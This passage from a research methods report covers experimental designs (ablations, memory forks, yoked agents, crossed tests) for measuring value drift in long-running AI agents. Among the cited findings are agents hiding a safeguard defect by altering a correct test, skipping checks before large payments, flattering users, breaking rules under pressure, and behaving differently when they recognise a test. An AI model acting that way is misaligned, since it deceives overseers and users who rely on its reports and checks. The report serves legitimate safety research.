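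To find the cause of the drift, the researchers ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of the setup at a time. In one, they replaced the whole profit phase with a single message that repeated one token until it matched the original length. Drift was much lower on every measure except Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell, whereas it should have stayed high if length were the cause.

Next, the researchers kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift was high and rose with the number of these exchanges. They take this as a sign that agents continue whatever pattern they find in their past replies. However, an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, which the scoring counts as maximum drift. The test is therefore evidence of copying, but not of a growing preference for profit.

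The researchers also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase, and Sonnet made some investments against its goal when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and a large gap between the two models remained. In a further test without pressure, the researchers cleared the context after the profit phase but kept the portfolio. Drift no longer rose with the length of the phase, so the growing complexity of the portfolio was not the cause.

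The researchers call the evidence for copying "suggestive" because most of the correlations behind it were not significant. For each model, they correlated drift in the random-string test with drift in the original experiment across five phase lengths. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and only one of the six they could calculate did.

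The models date from 2024, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer ones largely resist the original pressure. The method is still useful, although random strings are an extreme replacement. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a gentler version that replaces the model's earlier replies with neutral text, which is short in one condition and as long as each original reply in the other. Comparing the two isolates the effect of length.

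### Shifted beliefs and broken counters

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long task. GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers to political questions after reading books and other publications by political and historical figures. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the lead author, uses the word "trained" for this reading, but Grok 4 only read the texts in its context, and its weights did not change.

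Length probably isn't the main cause of the political shifts, because the answers tended to move towards the politics of the text. When the researchers varied the length of the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, the shift generally grew with length for conservative texts, but for progressive ones it appeared early or not at all. On a small set of questions, Grok 4 shifted on 90 percent after reading the full conservative texts, and on 83 to 90 percent after reading versions with up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to the questions masked. The researchers attribute the shift to the overall framing of the texts.

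A neutral book of the same length would have been a better control, because a masked political book is still political. The percentages also include any answers that would have changed if the questions had simply been repeated. The researchers measured the shift immediately after the task, with the material still in context, so they can't tell whether it would last.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) examined which abilities suffer over a long run. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, processed 400 records in sequence. For each record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers and recognise codes it had seen before. In 20 runs it never got the count wrong, but its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19 to 1.1 percent per step after step 200. Serval notes that this design doesn't separate the effects of time, context length and the number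 of stored items.

When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions showed no clear change. A shorter insert listing the codes already seen made the count even less accurate, so length can't be the whole explanation. An exact reminder of the count before each message prevented the errors. The office agent's good everyday work therefore doesn't rule out a context effect on its candour.

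### Crossing age with length

To separate the effect of context length from the effect of the agent's history, the experimenters need to vary the two independently. Suppose the instructions and the notes that record the office agent's history take up 4,000 tokens, and the other 56,000 are routine material such as file listings. The experimenters can then test the day-one agent and the session-200 agent, each with and without the routine material. They run these tests on forks, which are copies of the agent's full state that they discard afterward, so that adding or removing material doesn't affect the original run.

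The ordinary before-and-after comparison uses only two of the four combinations, the new agent with a short context (80 percent candid) and the old agent with a long one (75 percent). These invented results all fit that 5-point drop:

| Pattern | New, short | New, long | Old, short | Old, long | Age effect | Length effect | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly length | 80 | 76 | 79 | 75 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
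| Mostly age | 80 | 79 | 76 | 75 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Only in combination | 80 | 80 | 80 | 75 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −5 |

The age effect is the average difference between the old and the new agent at the two lengths:

*age effect* = ½[(old short − new short) + (old long − new long)]

The length effect is the corresponding average difference between long and short contexts. These are the two main effects. The interaction measures how much more the agent's age matters in a long context than in a short one:

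*interaction* = (old long − new long) − (old short − new short)

In the last row, the main effects are misleading on their own, because age and length have an effect only in combination. A flattering note that influences the agent only when the context is long would produce this pattern.

With 200 independent answers per combination, the standard error is 2.8 points for each main effect and 5.7 points for the interaction. Chance alone could therefore produce any of the effects in the table. To detect a 5-point effect with 80 percent power, the experimenters need about 500 answers per combination for a main effect and about 2,000 for the interaction. Testing a third, intermediate length would show whether the effect grows with the amount of text or appears as soon as any text is present.

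The content and position of the padding also matter. Hadeliya and colleagues found that coherent prose reduced GPT-4.1-nano's performance less than random tokens did, and that descriptions of other tasks reduced it most. Padding also did more harm after the task description than before it. For the office agent, the natural place for padding is before the test question, where the agent's old material would be.

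*Measuring What Persists* (2026) reports that a single block of bureaucratic text, looped to fill the context, shifted Claude Sonnet's behavior, while varied text of the same length caused no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens. The finding of no change is weaker than it looks, because all the distances between sets of answers stayed at √(ln 2), the maximum of a common measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance. If the study used that measure, it could not have detected a further change. It is safer to use two kinds of varied padding and check that they give similar results.

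Researchers who track a model's internal activity instead of its answers also need to control for context length. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) finds that padding alone substantially changes a model's internal representations and lowers its performance, so a large internal change is not in itself evidence of drift.

### When the deployed agent always has a long context

Some agents never work with a short context, and their history may be spread so widely through the context that shortening it would remove part of what they have learned. Experimenters can lengthen the new agent's context instead. Suppose the new agent gives 80 percent candid answers with a short context and 76 percent with a padded one, and the old agent gives 75 percent in its normal working state. The 4-point drop between the new agent's two scores is the effect of length, and the further 1-point drop to the old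 agent's score is the effect of its history at the length users encounter. Experimenters can't calculate the interaction between length and history without also testing the old agent with a short context, but that matters little if nobody will use it that way.

The 4-point loss is not value drift as defined here, since 56,000 tokens of file listings would cause the same loss in an agent on its first day. It matters just as much to the user, because the agent now doesn't mention some cost overruns that it would have mentioned at the start. The full 5 points are therefore relevant when deciding whether to keep using the agent. Repairing it requires knowing how much each cause contributes, because a shorter context may fix a length effect but leaves misleading notes in place.

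A length effect can also turn into drift. If a long context leads the office agent to omit bad news in session 150, those reports may enter its memory as examples of finished work, and it may copy them later. Where the notes still fit into a short context, the experimenters can check for this by testing the old agent with its notes but without the routine material. If it is still less candid than the new agent, the change no longer depends on context length.

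## Memory conditions that show what causes a change

If the office agent still gives only 75 percent candid answers when experimenters test it with its notes but without the routine material, while a fresh agent gives 80 percent, the notes are the likely cause. Unlike an empty memory, the notes add text to the context, record particular facts and lessons in a particular order, and concern this user and this agent's own work. To find out which of these differences matters, experimenters can fork the agent, alter one property of the memory in each copy, and give every copy the same probe battery.

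### What each condition changes

Intact memory is the agent's own memory, unchanged. With blank memory, the agent keeps its memory files and the tools for reading them, but the files are empty. Neutral memory has the same length and format as the real notes, but its content is unrelated to the value under test. For the office agent, it might be notes about file names and printer settings. Shuffled memory is made of real memories that experimenters have reordered, attached to the wrong people or tasks, or swapped between agents. Swapped memory is called exchanged memory, and the office agent might receive notes that another office agent wrote about a different user. A yoked agent receives the recorded experiences of another agent, so it goes through the same events without having made the choices that caused them.

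Each condition is informative only when compared with another. The scores below are invented examples, showing the percentage of the office agent's answers that were candid at session 200.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Scores | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short neutral memory against blank memory | Presence of any memory | 80 against 80 | 0 |
| Long neutral memory against short neutral memory | Length | 79 against 80 | −1 |
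| Intact memory against neutral memory of the same length | Content | 75 against 79 | −4 |
| Intact memory against the same entries reordered | Order | 75 against 75 | 0 |
| Intact memory against exchanged memory | Fit to this agent and its user | 75 against 77 | −2 |
| The agent's own history against a yoked agent's | Having caused the events oneself | 75 against 75 | 0 |

The effects of presence, length and content add up to the whole 5-point drop. In the exchanged-memory condition, another agent's notes lower candour from 79 to 77 percent. About half of the content effect therefore comes from things any office agent's notes might contain, and the rest from something specific to this agent and its user.

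With 200 answers per condition, each of these differences has a standard error of about 4 points. To detect the 2-point effect of fit with 80 percent power, the experimenters would need more than 6,000 independent answers per condition. It therefore makes sense to compare intact with neutral memory first and to split the effect into its parts only if it is large.

### Blank and exchanged memory

In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used forks of this kind on a small model they had trained to keep its working notes in files. Its tasks were shopping, software repair, research questions and machine-learning development. Whenever the context filled up, the harness replaced it, and the agent had to continue from its files. Immediately after the first replacement, they forked the agent into three copies. The first kept its files, the second had the same files,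 emptied, and the third had files of matched length from a different task of the same kind. The third condition, which the paper calls "shuffled", is what this report calls exchanged memory.

Blank memory lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points and exchanged memory by 11.5. The exchanged files contained the same amount and kind of text, so the agent benefited mainly from notes that fitted its task, rather than from having any notes at all. With at most 512 tasks, the 2.6-point gap between the two conditions is probably too small to interpret. The effects also varied widely by type of task. Blank memory did the most harm in shopping (29.4 points), where later purchases depend on earlier ones, and exchanged memory did the most harm on research questions (16.7 points).

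All of this concerns task success, and an agent that has lost its shopping list will fail whatever its values are. The same forks would work for measuring candour, although the copy with blank memory may be redundant. If the office agent's whole history is in its notes, that copy is the same as a fresh-context control.

### Neutral memory as a baseline

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) tests whether irrelevant facts about a user's private life affect an agent's professional work. In one of its 105 scenarios, the agent remembers that the user likes to skim novels and must choose between quick and comprehensive validation before merging a large product catalogue. Each scenario has a version with no memory, one with five or six memories that reflect a trait such as impatience or thrift, and one with neutral memories matched to these in structure, length and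 detail.

The researchers count how many of the critical settings change from their no-memory value to a worse one, and divide by the number of critical settings. The result is the degradation rate *r*, and the drift is

*Δ* = *r*(biased memory) − *r*(neutral memory)

Across eight models, the degradation rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. Like the drift score of Arike and colleagues, this rate counts changes in only one direction, so chance variation alone makes it positive. The neutral rate includes both this noise and any effect of simply having a memory, so subtracting it from the biased rate removes both.

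The drift rates are high, from 0.33 to 0.78 depending on the model, partly because the scenarios are a stress test. Another model rewrote each scenario up to four times to find the version that made GPT-5.2 drift most. The rates therefore show how strong the effect can be, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

Dabas and colleagues also shuffled the biased memories, giving each set to a different scenario that targeted the same trait but shared no key words with the memories. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85 percent of the original effect and GPT-5.4 kept 41 percent. More than half of the effect in GPT-5.4 depended on the match between memory and task, perhaps on shared words such as "quick". The scenarios involve trade-offs such as speed against care, so the outcome reflects values more closely than task success does. But the experimenters supplied all the memories at once, so they showed a possible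 cause of drift without observing an agent drift.

A neutral memory can also serve as a placebo. Hagar (2026) introduced TRACE, a tool for varying one component of an agent at a time, in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* and used it to test whether a single remembered fact changes the sources an agent cites about the 2026 US midterm elections. Six models answered each of five questions ten times under each of ten memory conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials. The conditions included no memory, the user's party, a favourite publisher, distrust of the mainstream media and the placebo, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." All models saw the same ten search results, and each trial with a memory was paired with a no-memory trial that showed the results in the same order.

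Averaged over the six models, the houseplant memory had no detectable effect on any of five outcomes, though this doesn't prove that it had none. The memory about media distrust increased citations of articles with false or conspiratorial claims by 6.3 percentage points, whether Hagar compared it with no memory or with the houseplant memory. The baseline mattered for a smaller effect. The memory that the user was a Democrat moved citations to the left by 0.035 on a scale from −1 to 1 compared with no memory, which could be chance, but by 0.052 compared with the houseplant memory, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. Experimenters should therefore choose the baseline before they see the results.

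Two models did respond to the houseplant when analysed individually. Claude Opus 5.5 cited more right-leaning sources, and Claude Fable 5.1 cited the right-leaning publisher 20 points more often. The *p*-values were about 0.02, but six models and five outcomes gave 30 comparisons, so one or two such results would be expected by chance. The study's outcome, which sources an agent shows a voter, has some bearing on values, but favouring a newspaper the user likes may just be ordinary personalisation.

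Two studies link drops in task performance to the content of memories. *MemTrapBench* (2026) reports that every memory method it tested made models perform worse on its tasks than having no memory, and attributes this to the content of the memories rather than context length alone. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) reports that a memory that conflicted with the task harmed web-browsing agents' performance equally wherever it appeared in the prompt.

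Neutral text for a test of values can be hard to find. A note that the user prefers one-page reports doesn't mention bad news, but a one-page report leaves less room for it. The office experimenters could use several sets of neutral notes and check that candour is about the same with each.

### Harmless sessions with harmful effects later

The researchers wrote the memories in these experiments on private traits and elections, but in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own. An agent first did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user said it didn't need to keep asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session, the researchers gave the same model a high-stakes task, such as a payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account. The model had either no memory,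 the raw transcript of the chore or the note.

Without memory, the two models tested most thoroughly skipped a necessary check before acting in less than 1 percent of episodes. With their own notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81 percent of episodes and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. With raw transcripts, the rates were 10 to 60 percent.

The transcript and the note record the same events, so comparing them shows how much depends on how the agent writes its memory. A judge rated 93 percent of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But transcripts also differ from notes in length and format, and the judge's ratings did not consistently predict unsafe actions. A cleaner test would compare two versions of the same note that differ only in whether the permission is limited to cleaning up files. This would also help show whether the agent has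 become less cautious or is applying an instruction too widely. If the limited version restores the checks, the second explanation is more likely.

Liang and colleagues also used memories with opposite content. In some sessions, users described a painful event and asked for kindness. In others, they described harm from feedback that had let errors through. With notes from the sessions about kindness, all five Claude models preferred the user's weaker poem 26 to 35 percentage points more often. With notes from the sessions about harmful feedback, all five chose the user's poem less often even though it was the stronger one, and Opus 4.7's rate fell from 55 to 24 percent. Having a memory can't by itself explain shifts in opposite directions, so the content must matter. For the office agent, opposite notes could supplement the neutral ones, since comparing opposite notes doesn't require truly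 neutral text.

In a third experiment, agents spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests. They then encountered a correct test that exposed a defect in a safeguard, such as an access check. With its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test in 82 percent of episodes so that it no longer revealed the defect. It did this in 1 percent of episodes with transcripts and 3 percent with no memory.

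Among the experiments with blank, neutral or self-written memory, those that measure skipped checks, flattery and hidden defects come closest to measuring value drift, because these are matters of conduct. But the change can be abrupt. In Sonnet 4.6, notes from a single session of test repairs raised the rate of hidden defects from 11 to 52 percent. An experiment with checkpoints every 20 sessions would record that as one jump.

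### Notes and histories from another agent

Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, studied whether working conditions change the political attitudes that agents express. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document. Across 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, they varied the work, the pay, the manager's tone and the threat of replacement in every combination. In the grinding version, the manager rejected adequate summaries five or six times without explaining why. Each agent then answered survey questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

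Agents that had done the grinding work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The shift was only 2 to 5 percent along the scale, but for Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.6 standard deviations. Pay and the manager's tone made no large difference. Because the experimenters assigned the conditions, the grinding version must have caused the shift, but it also made the conversation longer, which may explain some of the effect. A comparison group that received five or six friendly requests for small additions would separate the effect of the rejections from that of length.

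The follow-up largely avoids this problem, though *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes it as smaller and more preliminary. Agents wrote a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance, and new agents read the notes and then did only the light work. Those with notes from grinding sessions were still more critical of the system, although the notes rarely mentioned politics. Since all the new agents did the same work, the difference must come from the notes. The follow-up measured stated attitudes, and an agent that endorses radical change in a survey may still write the same summaries.

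In experiments by Menon and colleagues, GPT-4o mini managed a simulated fund for 30 steps and drifted from its assigned goal of maximising profit. Another model then inherited the whole history and ran the fund for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had shown practically no drift when they ran the fund from the beginning, but they generally moved further from the goal after taking over. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to it. The takeover changed both who had written the history and whether the history contained drift. Separating these effects would require the models to also take over from a GPT-4o mini run that had kept to its goal. All the takeovers in this experiment continued one recorded run, so the result may depend on that run's particular events.

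Menon and colleagues suspected that agents might be influenced more strongly by messages they had written themselves. In a separate test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. But every model continued its own history, so the test doesn't show whether authorship mattered. Testing that would require a comparison in which each model continued from 15 similar steps by another model.

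### Yoking and Church's objection

A yoked design addresses authorship directly. For the office agent, it would work as follows:

1. The experimenters start two copies from the same saved state.
2. The first copy works with a simulated user, who thanks it for a pleasant report whenever it leaves out bad news.
3. The second, yoked copy gets the same tasks and the same thanks in the same sessions, whatever it writes.
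4. At each checkpoint, the experimenters give the probe battery to forks of both copies.

Both copies are thanked equally often and at the same times, but only the first copy's behavior caused the thanks. If the first copy becomes less candid than the yoked copy, the likely reason is that it caused the thanks it received.

Yoking comes from animal experiments in which one animal's responses produce food or a shock and its partner receives the same thing at the same moment. The psychologist Russell Church pointed out in 1964 that the group of animals that cause the events and the group of partners can differ even if causing the events has no effect in itself. Individuals differ in how strongly an event affects them, and these differences don't cancel out between the groups, because the first animal's sensitivity determines how many events both animals receive.

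The office agent can illustrate this. Suppose half of all agents are sensitive to thanks and lose half a point of candour each time, while the others lose nothing. As sensitive agents become less candid, they earn more thanks, so they collect 20 over the run and insensitive ones collect 4. Random pairing produces four equally common kinds of pair:

| First agent | Yoked agent | Thanks each receives | First agent's drop | Yoked agent's drop |
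| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | Sensitive | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitive | Insensitive | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Insensitive | Sensitive | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Insensitive | Insensitive | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 12 | 5 | 3 |

The first agents lose 5 points on average and the yoked agents lose 3, although each message has the same effect on an agent whether or not the agent earned it. When the first agent is more sensitive, both agents receive many messages of thanks, and the first agent loses many more points than the yoked agent. When the yoked agent is more sensitive, both receive few messages, and the yoked agent loses only slightly more than the first.

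At the start, this objection does not apply to identical copies of one model, because they have the same weights and memory and so are equally sensitive. Their sensitivity may diverge later, because some of the chance variation in their wording ends up in memory. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, Opus 4.7 wrote a note after only about 70 percent of the sessions in which users asked for rigorous criticism. If one copy records that the user likes upbeat reports and the other records nothing, they may respond differently to the next thank-you message, and Church's mechanism can begin.

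The experimenters can check for this by giving each recorded history to several yoked copies. If those copies end up far apart in candour, their sensitivity probably varies too much for a simple comparison. Fixing the number of thanks also helps, for instance by having the user thank the agent only for the most upbeat report in every ten sessions. The first agent's choices still determine which report earns thanks, but a sensitive agent can no longer earn more of them. In the example, both groups would then have the same average drop.

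With language models, the yoked copy can also receive too much of the first copy's record. If it gets all the replies, reasoning and notes as well as the events, it has the same weights and text as the first copy, so it will behave the same apart from sampling noise. Having caused an event can therefore affect such an agent only through what its memory contains, such as its reasons for leaving out the bad news. If the yoked copy receives only the events, it may get thanks for a pleasant report just after writing a frank one, and the mismatch could affect it too. A reasonable compromise is to give it the first copy's reports and the user's replies but not the first copy's reasoning, and to state in the results what was withheld.

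### Manipulations that leave the content in place

Shuffling agents' memory can leave intact much of the information it was meant to disrupt. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) studied groups of six agents that answered questions together. Two agents in each group held passages with evidence, and the other four held distracting passages. Each agent kept numerical records of how useful it had been to consult each member of the group, including itself. After 40 questions, the groups answered 40 more with empty memory, with their own records or with shuffled records. The shuffle attached each record about another agent to the wrong agent but left the agents' records about themselves in place.

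Across 12 replicates, 47 of the 144 records about agents with evidence (32.6 percent) were still attached to an agent with evidence after the shuffle. Of these, 24 were records that such agents kept about themselves, and 23 had moved from one agent with evidence to the other. The second number was predictable, because the agents without evidence held 96 records about the two agents with evidence, and each record had a one-in-four chance of moving to the other agent with evidence, which gives an expected 24.

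The comparison therefore tests only a partial loss of fit. It measured regret, the shortfall from consulting the best peer in hindsight. With Qwen3-32B, the agents' own records reduced regret by 7.4 percent compared with either empty or shuffled records. With Gemma-4-31B, the reduction compared with shuffled records was 4.7 percent and could be due to chance. Fit may matter less for Gemma's groups, or the shuffle may have been too weak to show an effect. The study provides no direct evidence about values, because regret reflects whom the agents consulted and neither model showed a detectable change in the accuracy of its answers.

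Chu and colleagues propose resetting the agents' records about themselves and attaching every record about an agent with evidence to an agent without it. This would completely break the link between the records and the agents they describe, but it would also make the memory systematically misleading. A comparison with this condition would mix the effect of losing good information with the harm done by bad information. Giving every peer the same average record would remove the information without misleading anyone.

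A scrambled text can also remain readable. In Chan (2026), *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played a strategy game set in ancient China, and one of them received a text from the I Ching, a Chinese book of divination, before each round. To test whether the text's meaning mattered, Chan shuffled its words in one condition. The program split the text at spaces, but Classical Chinese has no spaces between words, so the Chinese passages stayed intact and the model could read them. Chan also deliberately kept the English titles, such as "Peace".

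The state of Qi won 5 of 10 games with the scrambled text, whereas Yan won 7 of 11 with a plain prompt to reflect. Chan acknowledges that some content survived the scrambling, so this result can't rule out an effect of meaning. The games in each condition also shared one accumulating memory, so their results are not independent. Wins in a strategy game again measure task success rather than values.

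The same experiment accidentally included a blank condition, which failed. In six games with the unscrambled oracle, the configuration supplied only the number of each I Ching symbol, without its name or text, and the model filled in names and meanings from its training. The office agent could similarly fill in the contents of an emptied file if it were still named "client-dislikes-bad-news". Luo and colleagues also kept the file names in their blank condition, although this was probably harmless for their tasks.

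Experimenters can test for such leaks before the run by giving the altered memory to a separate copy of the model and asking it how the user feels about bad news. If the copy guesses correctly more often than it does with an empty memory and neutral file names, some of the content is still in the altered memory.

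## Fixed test scenarios, behaviour at work, and the judge that scores them

So far the office agent's scores have come from a probe battery of 50 fixed scenarios, on the assumption that the judge applied the same standard to every answer. Because the scenarios never change, a different answer can't be due to a different question. But users depend on the agent's in-situ behaviour, meaning what it does in its actual work, where no two requests are quite alike. Its candour at work could drop because the requests got harder, and its candour on the battery could drop without a matching drop at work.

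### Why a fixed battery can mislead

Anthropic warns, in a post on its search for alignment failures, that a model may behave differently if it recognises a situation as an evaluation. An agent that is more candid in tests than at work would score too high at every checkpoint, but the error would cancel when the experimenters subtract one checkpoint's score from another's. It would not cancel if the share of scenarios the agent recognises as tests changed over time. Suppose the office agent states the unwelcome fact in 90 percent of the scenarios it takes for tests and in 70 percent of those it takes for work. If it recognises half of the scenarios as tests on day one, it scores 80 percent. If it recognises only a quarter at session 200, because its notes now describe many similar requests, it scores 75 percent, although its behaviour in each kind of situation has not changed. The experimenters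 can check for this by asking the agent, after it has answered, whether the request seemed genuine. Its guess is rough evidence, but a large change in the share of scenarios it takes for tests would be a warning.

The choice of scenarios can also create a false decline. If experimenters try 500 scenarios and keep the 50 with the most candid answers, some of those scores will be high by luck, and the next measurement will be lower even if the agent hasn't changed. They can avoid this by using one set of answers to choose the scenarios and a new set of answers to those scenarios as the baseline.

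Many test batteries ask an agent about its values instead of giving it a chance to act on them. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for long-lived agents, notes that a system may recall how it ranks its values and still choose an action that contradicts that ranking. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) reports that a model can fully adopt a persona's voice without changing its behaviour at all. ANCHOR, a study of 27 personas in 2,008 conversations, also found that questionnaire results did not match turn-by-turn behaviour.

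Such a disagreement doesn't by itself show that the questionnaire is the worse measure. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) compared three profiles of 75 simulated personas with outside ratings. The personas' self-reports correlated with the ratings at 0.62, their choices in scenarios at 0.57 and their open-ended replies at 0.52. These differences are small, and the ratings concern a character's personality rather than its conduct in a job. Conduct matters more for the office agent, because a sincere statement that it values candour doesn't help a user whose report omits a cost overrun.

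How a question is asked affects scores even on plain facts. Zhu and colleagues, whose AgingBench tests agents' memory over many sessions, asked for remembered values directly and also set tasks that needed those values without stating them, such as drafting an email to "my gym". Accuracy was lower in the tasks, and most of the failed drafts still looked complete. They therefore treat scores on direct questions as a rough upper bound on reliability in use. For the same reason, the office battery should include the cost overrun among the material for an ordinary report and see whether the agent mentions it, rather than ask whether it would.

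### Why logs of real work can mislead too

The values a model expresses depend heavily on what it is working on. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic just analyzed 700,000 Claude conversations*, Claude emphasised "healthy boundaries" when users wanted advice on relationships and accuracy when they discussed historical events. If an agent moved from one kind of work to the other, its log would appear to show a change of values. The agent might be behaving as its developer intended, since Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* describes the aim as good judgment and sound values that Claude can apply to the context.

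Conversation length also matters. In *Model vs. User* (2026), the assistant expressed one value strongly at the start of simulated conversations, but this weakened over the following turns toward the user's own leaning, even when nobody steered the assistant. If the office agent's later sessions contain longer exchanges, its average candour could fall for this reason alone, so experimenters should compare replies from the same point in a conversation. The agent's behaviour can also affect which tasks it receives. A user who dislikes frank reports may stop sending it budgets, which leaves it with fewer occasions to be frank.

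In a laboratory, experimenters can give every run the same tasks in a different random order. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, where coding agents handled 12 requests in a small software project and had to obey a rule that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the rule required the agent to pass on user records in full for later analysis, and the opposite rule required it to anonymise them. The researchers ran each version with and without pressure, which came from code comments that argued for breaking the rule. Some comments were friendly tips from a colleague and others were notices about regulators. The researchers tested three models on three pairs of values, with ten runs for each combination of rule and pressure.

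The runs without pressure serve as the baseline, and the two opposite rules show which value a model favours. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule to pass on full records when nobody argued against it, but almost always broke it under pressure for privacy. It hardly ever broke the opposite rule. When a rule put speed before security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate under pressure reached 100 percent by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 also rarely broke a rule without pressure. Grok Code Fast 1 moved the other way on user data, sometimes giving up anonymisation under pressure.

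The order of the tasks varied, so harder tasks at the end can't explain a rise in violations. But the agents read additional hostile comments with every request, so the longer an agent ran, the more pressure it was under. An agent that breaks the rule at the ninth request may have come to weigh security differently, or it may be responding to all the arguments it has read. The rates are also coarse because, with ten runs, a single run changes the rate at any step by 10 percentage points.

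### Exchanging early and late situations

To separate the effects of a changed agent from those of changed work, experimenters can test the early and late agents in both the early and late situations. A situation is everything the agent had in front of it just before it acted, except its own memory. For the office agent, that is the request, the files and the results from its tools.

Suppose the experimenters save snapshots at sessions 20 and 180. From the logs of the 20 sessions after each snapshot, they collect 200 occasions on which the agent had an unwelcome fact to report. They then replay all 400 to forks of both snapshots. These invented scores show the percentage of candid reports:

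| | Early situations | Late situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early agent | 82 | 75 |
| Late agent | 77 | 68 |

The logs alone contain only the 82 and the 68, a drop of 14 points. With the other two cells, the drop splits into three parts:

*agent* = 77 − 82 = −5

*situation* = 75 − 82 = −7

*interaction* = (68 − 75) − (77 − 82) = −2

On the early work, the late agent is 5 points less candid than the early agent. The early agent would itself have been 7 points less candid on the late work, so the work alone accounts for half of the 14-point drop. The remaining 2 points appear only when the late agent does the late work, perhaps because many late requests come from a client whom its notes describe as impatient. Averaging each effect over both rows or columns, as in the crossed test of age and context length, would give −6 for the agent and −8 for the situation, which is equally correct but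 divides the 2-point interaction between them.

With 200 independent situations per cell, the standard error is about 4 points for the agent's part and 6 for the interaction, so this study would be too small to establish either. These errors are somewhat smaller in practice because both agents face the same situations.

When old requests are replayed, the late agent may find its answers to the early ones in its notes, because it has already handled them. The experimenters can delete those notes from the fork or use similar requests that the agent never received. Late requests may refer to work the early agent never did, for example by asking it to follow the layout of the March report. Both agents should then get that report as a file. Tasks with several steps are harder to replay, because once an agent takes a different step, the recorded tool results no longer fit. The experimenters have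 to either stop the test at a single decision or simulate the working environment.

The split also doesn't show why the situations changed. If the user began asking for upbeat reports because the agent had been writing them, the resulting loss of candour counts as an effect of the changed situation, even though the agent helped change it.

The experimenters could run a simple version of this test on the coding agents of Saebo and colleagues. After the twelfth request, they could move a fork of an agent into a clean project with the same rule and no comments. If the fork kept breaking the rule, comments in its current files could not be the cause, though it would still have the earlier comments in its context.

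### Testing without leaving a trace

If the office experimenters gave the battery to the running agent at ten checkpoints, its history would contain 500 scenarios about unwelcome facts. These repeated requests for bad news might make the agent more candid. This effect of measurement on the thing measured is called reactivity. Testing forks of the agent instead prevents it. *ContextEcho* used forks at 12 points in a coding session of 9,643 agent steps. Where forking is impossible, experimenters can leave a second group of runs untested until the final checkpoint. The difference between the groups at that point estimates the effect of the earlier tests.

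A fork protects only what it copies, so an email that the fork really sends, or a file it changes in a shared folder, can still reach the original run. Even a test that only reads the original memory will change what the agent finds next time if the harness records when each note was last retrieved and favours recently used ones. Forking also doesn't make a test look like work. *ContextEcho* preceded every question with a message asking the model to set the coding task aside for something brief and unrelated. The control condition had the same message, so the message can't explain the difference between conditions, but the answers may be poor evidence of how the agent behaves while it is coding.

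AgingBench keeps memory and testing apart in a similar way. Only ordinary sessions change the agent's memory. At each checkpoint, the agent reads that memory and answers questions, which a program scores against an answer key. Zhu and colleagues mostly tested each pairing of memory system and model on 18 different timelines, in runs of 50 sessions with ten checkpoints.

They also used paired control runs to measure the effect of replacing the model that maintains the memory. One run got a new model at session 30, and an otherwise identical run kept the old one. In one test with Claude models, a memory that repeatedly rewrites itself lost an additional 64 percent of its stored facts by session 50 relative to its control. Systems that store the raw text lost almost nothing. In a test with GPT models, an agent that managed its own notes kept 21 percent more facts after the replacement. Without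 the paired run, ordinary forgetting would have hidden this benefit.

To locate errors within a run, Zhu and colleagues replaced parts of the memory system with an oracle, a stand-in that always supplies the right material. *A*₁ is the agent's normal accuracy. For *A*₂, the oracle finds the relevant entries in the agent's own notes, and for *A*₃ it supplies the relevant passages from the original history. The errors then divide as follows:

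*retrieval error* = *A*₂ − *A*₁

*writing error* = *A*₃ − *A*₂

*use error* = 1 − *A*₃

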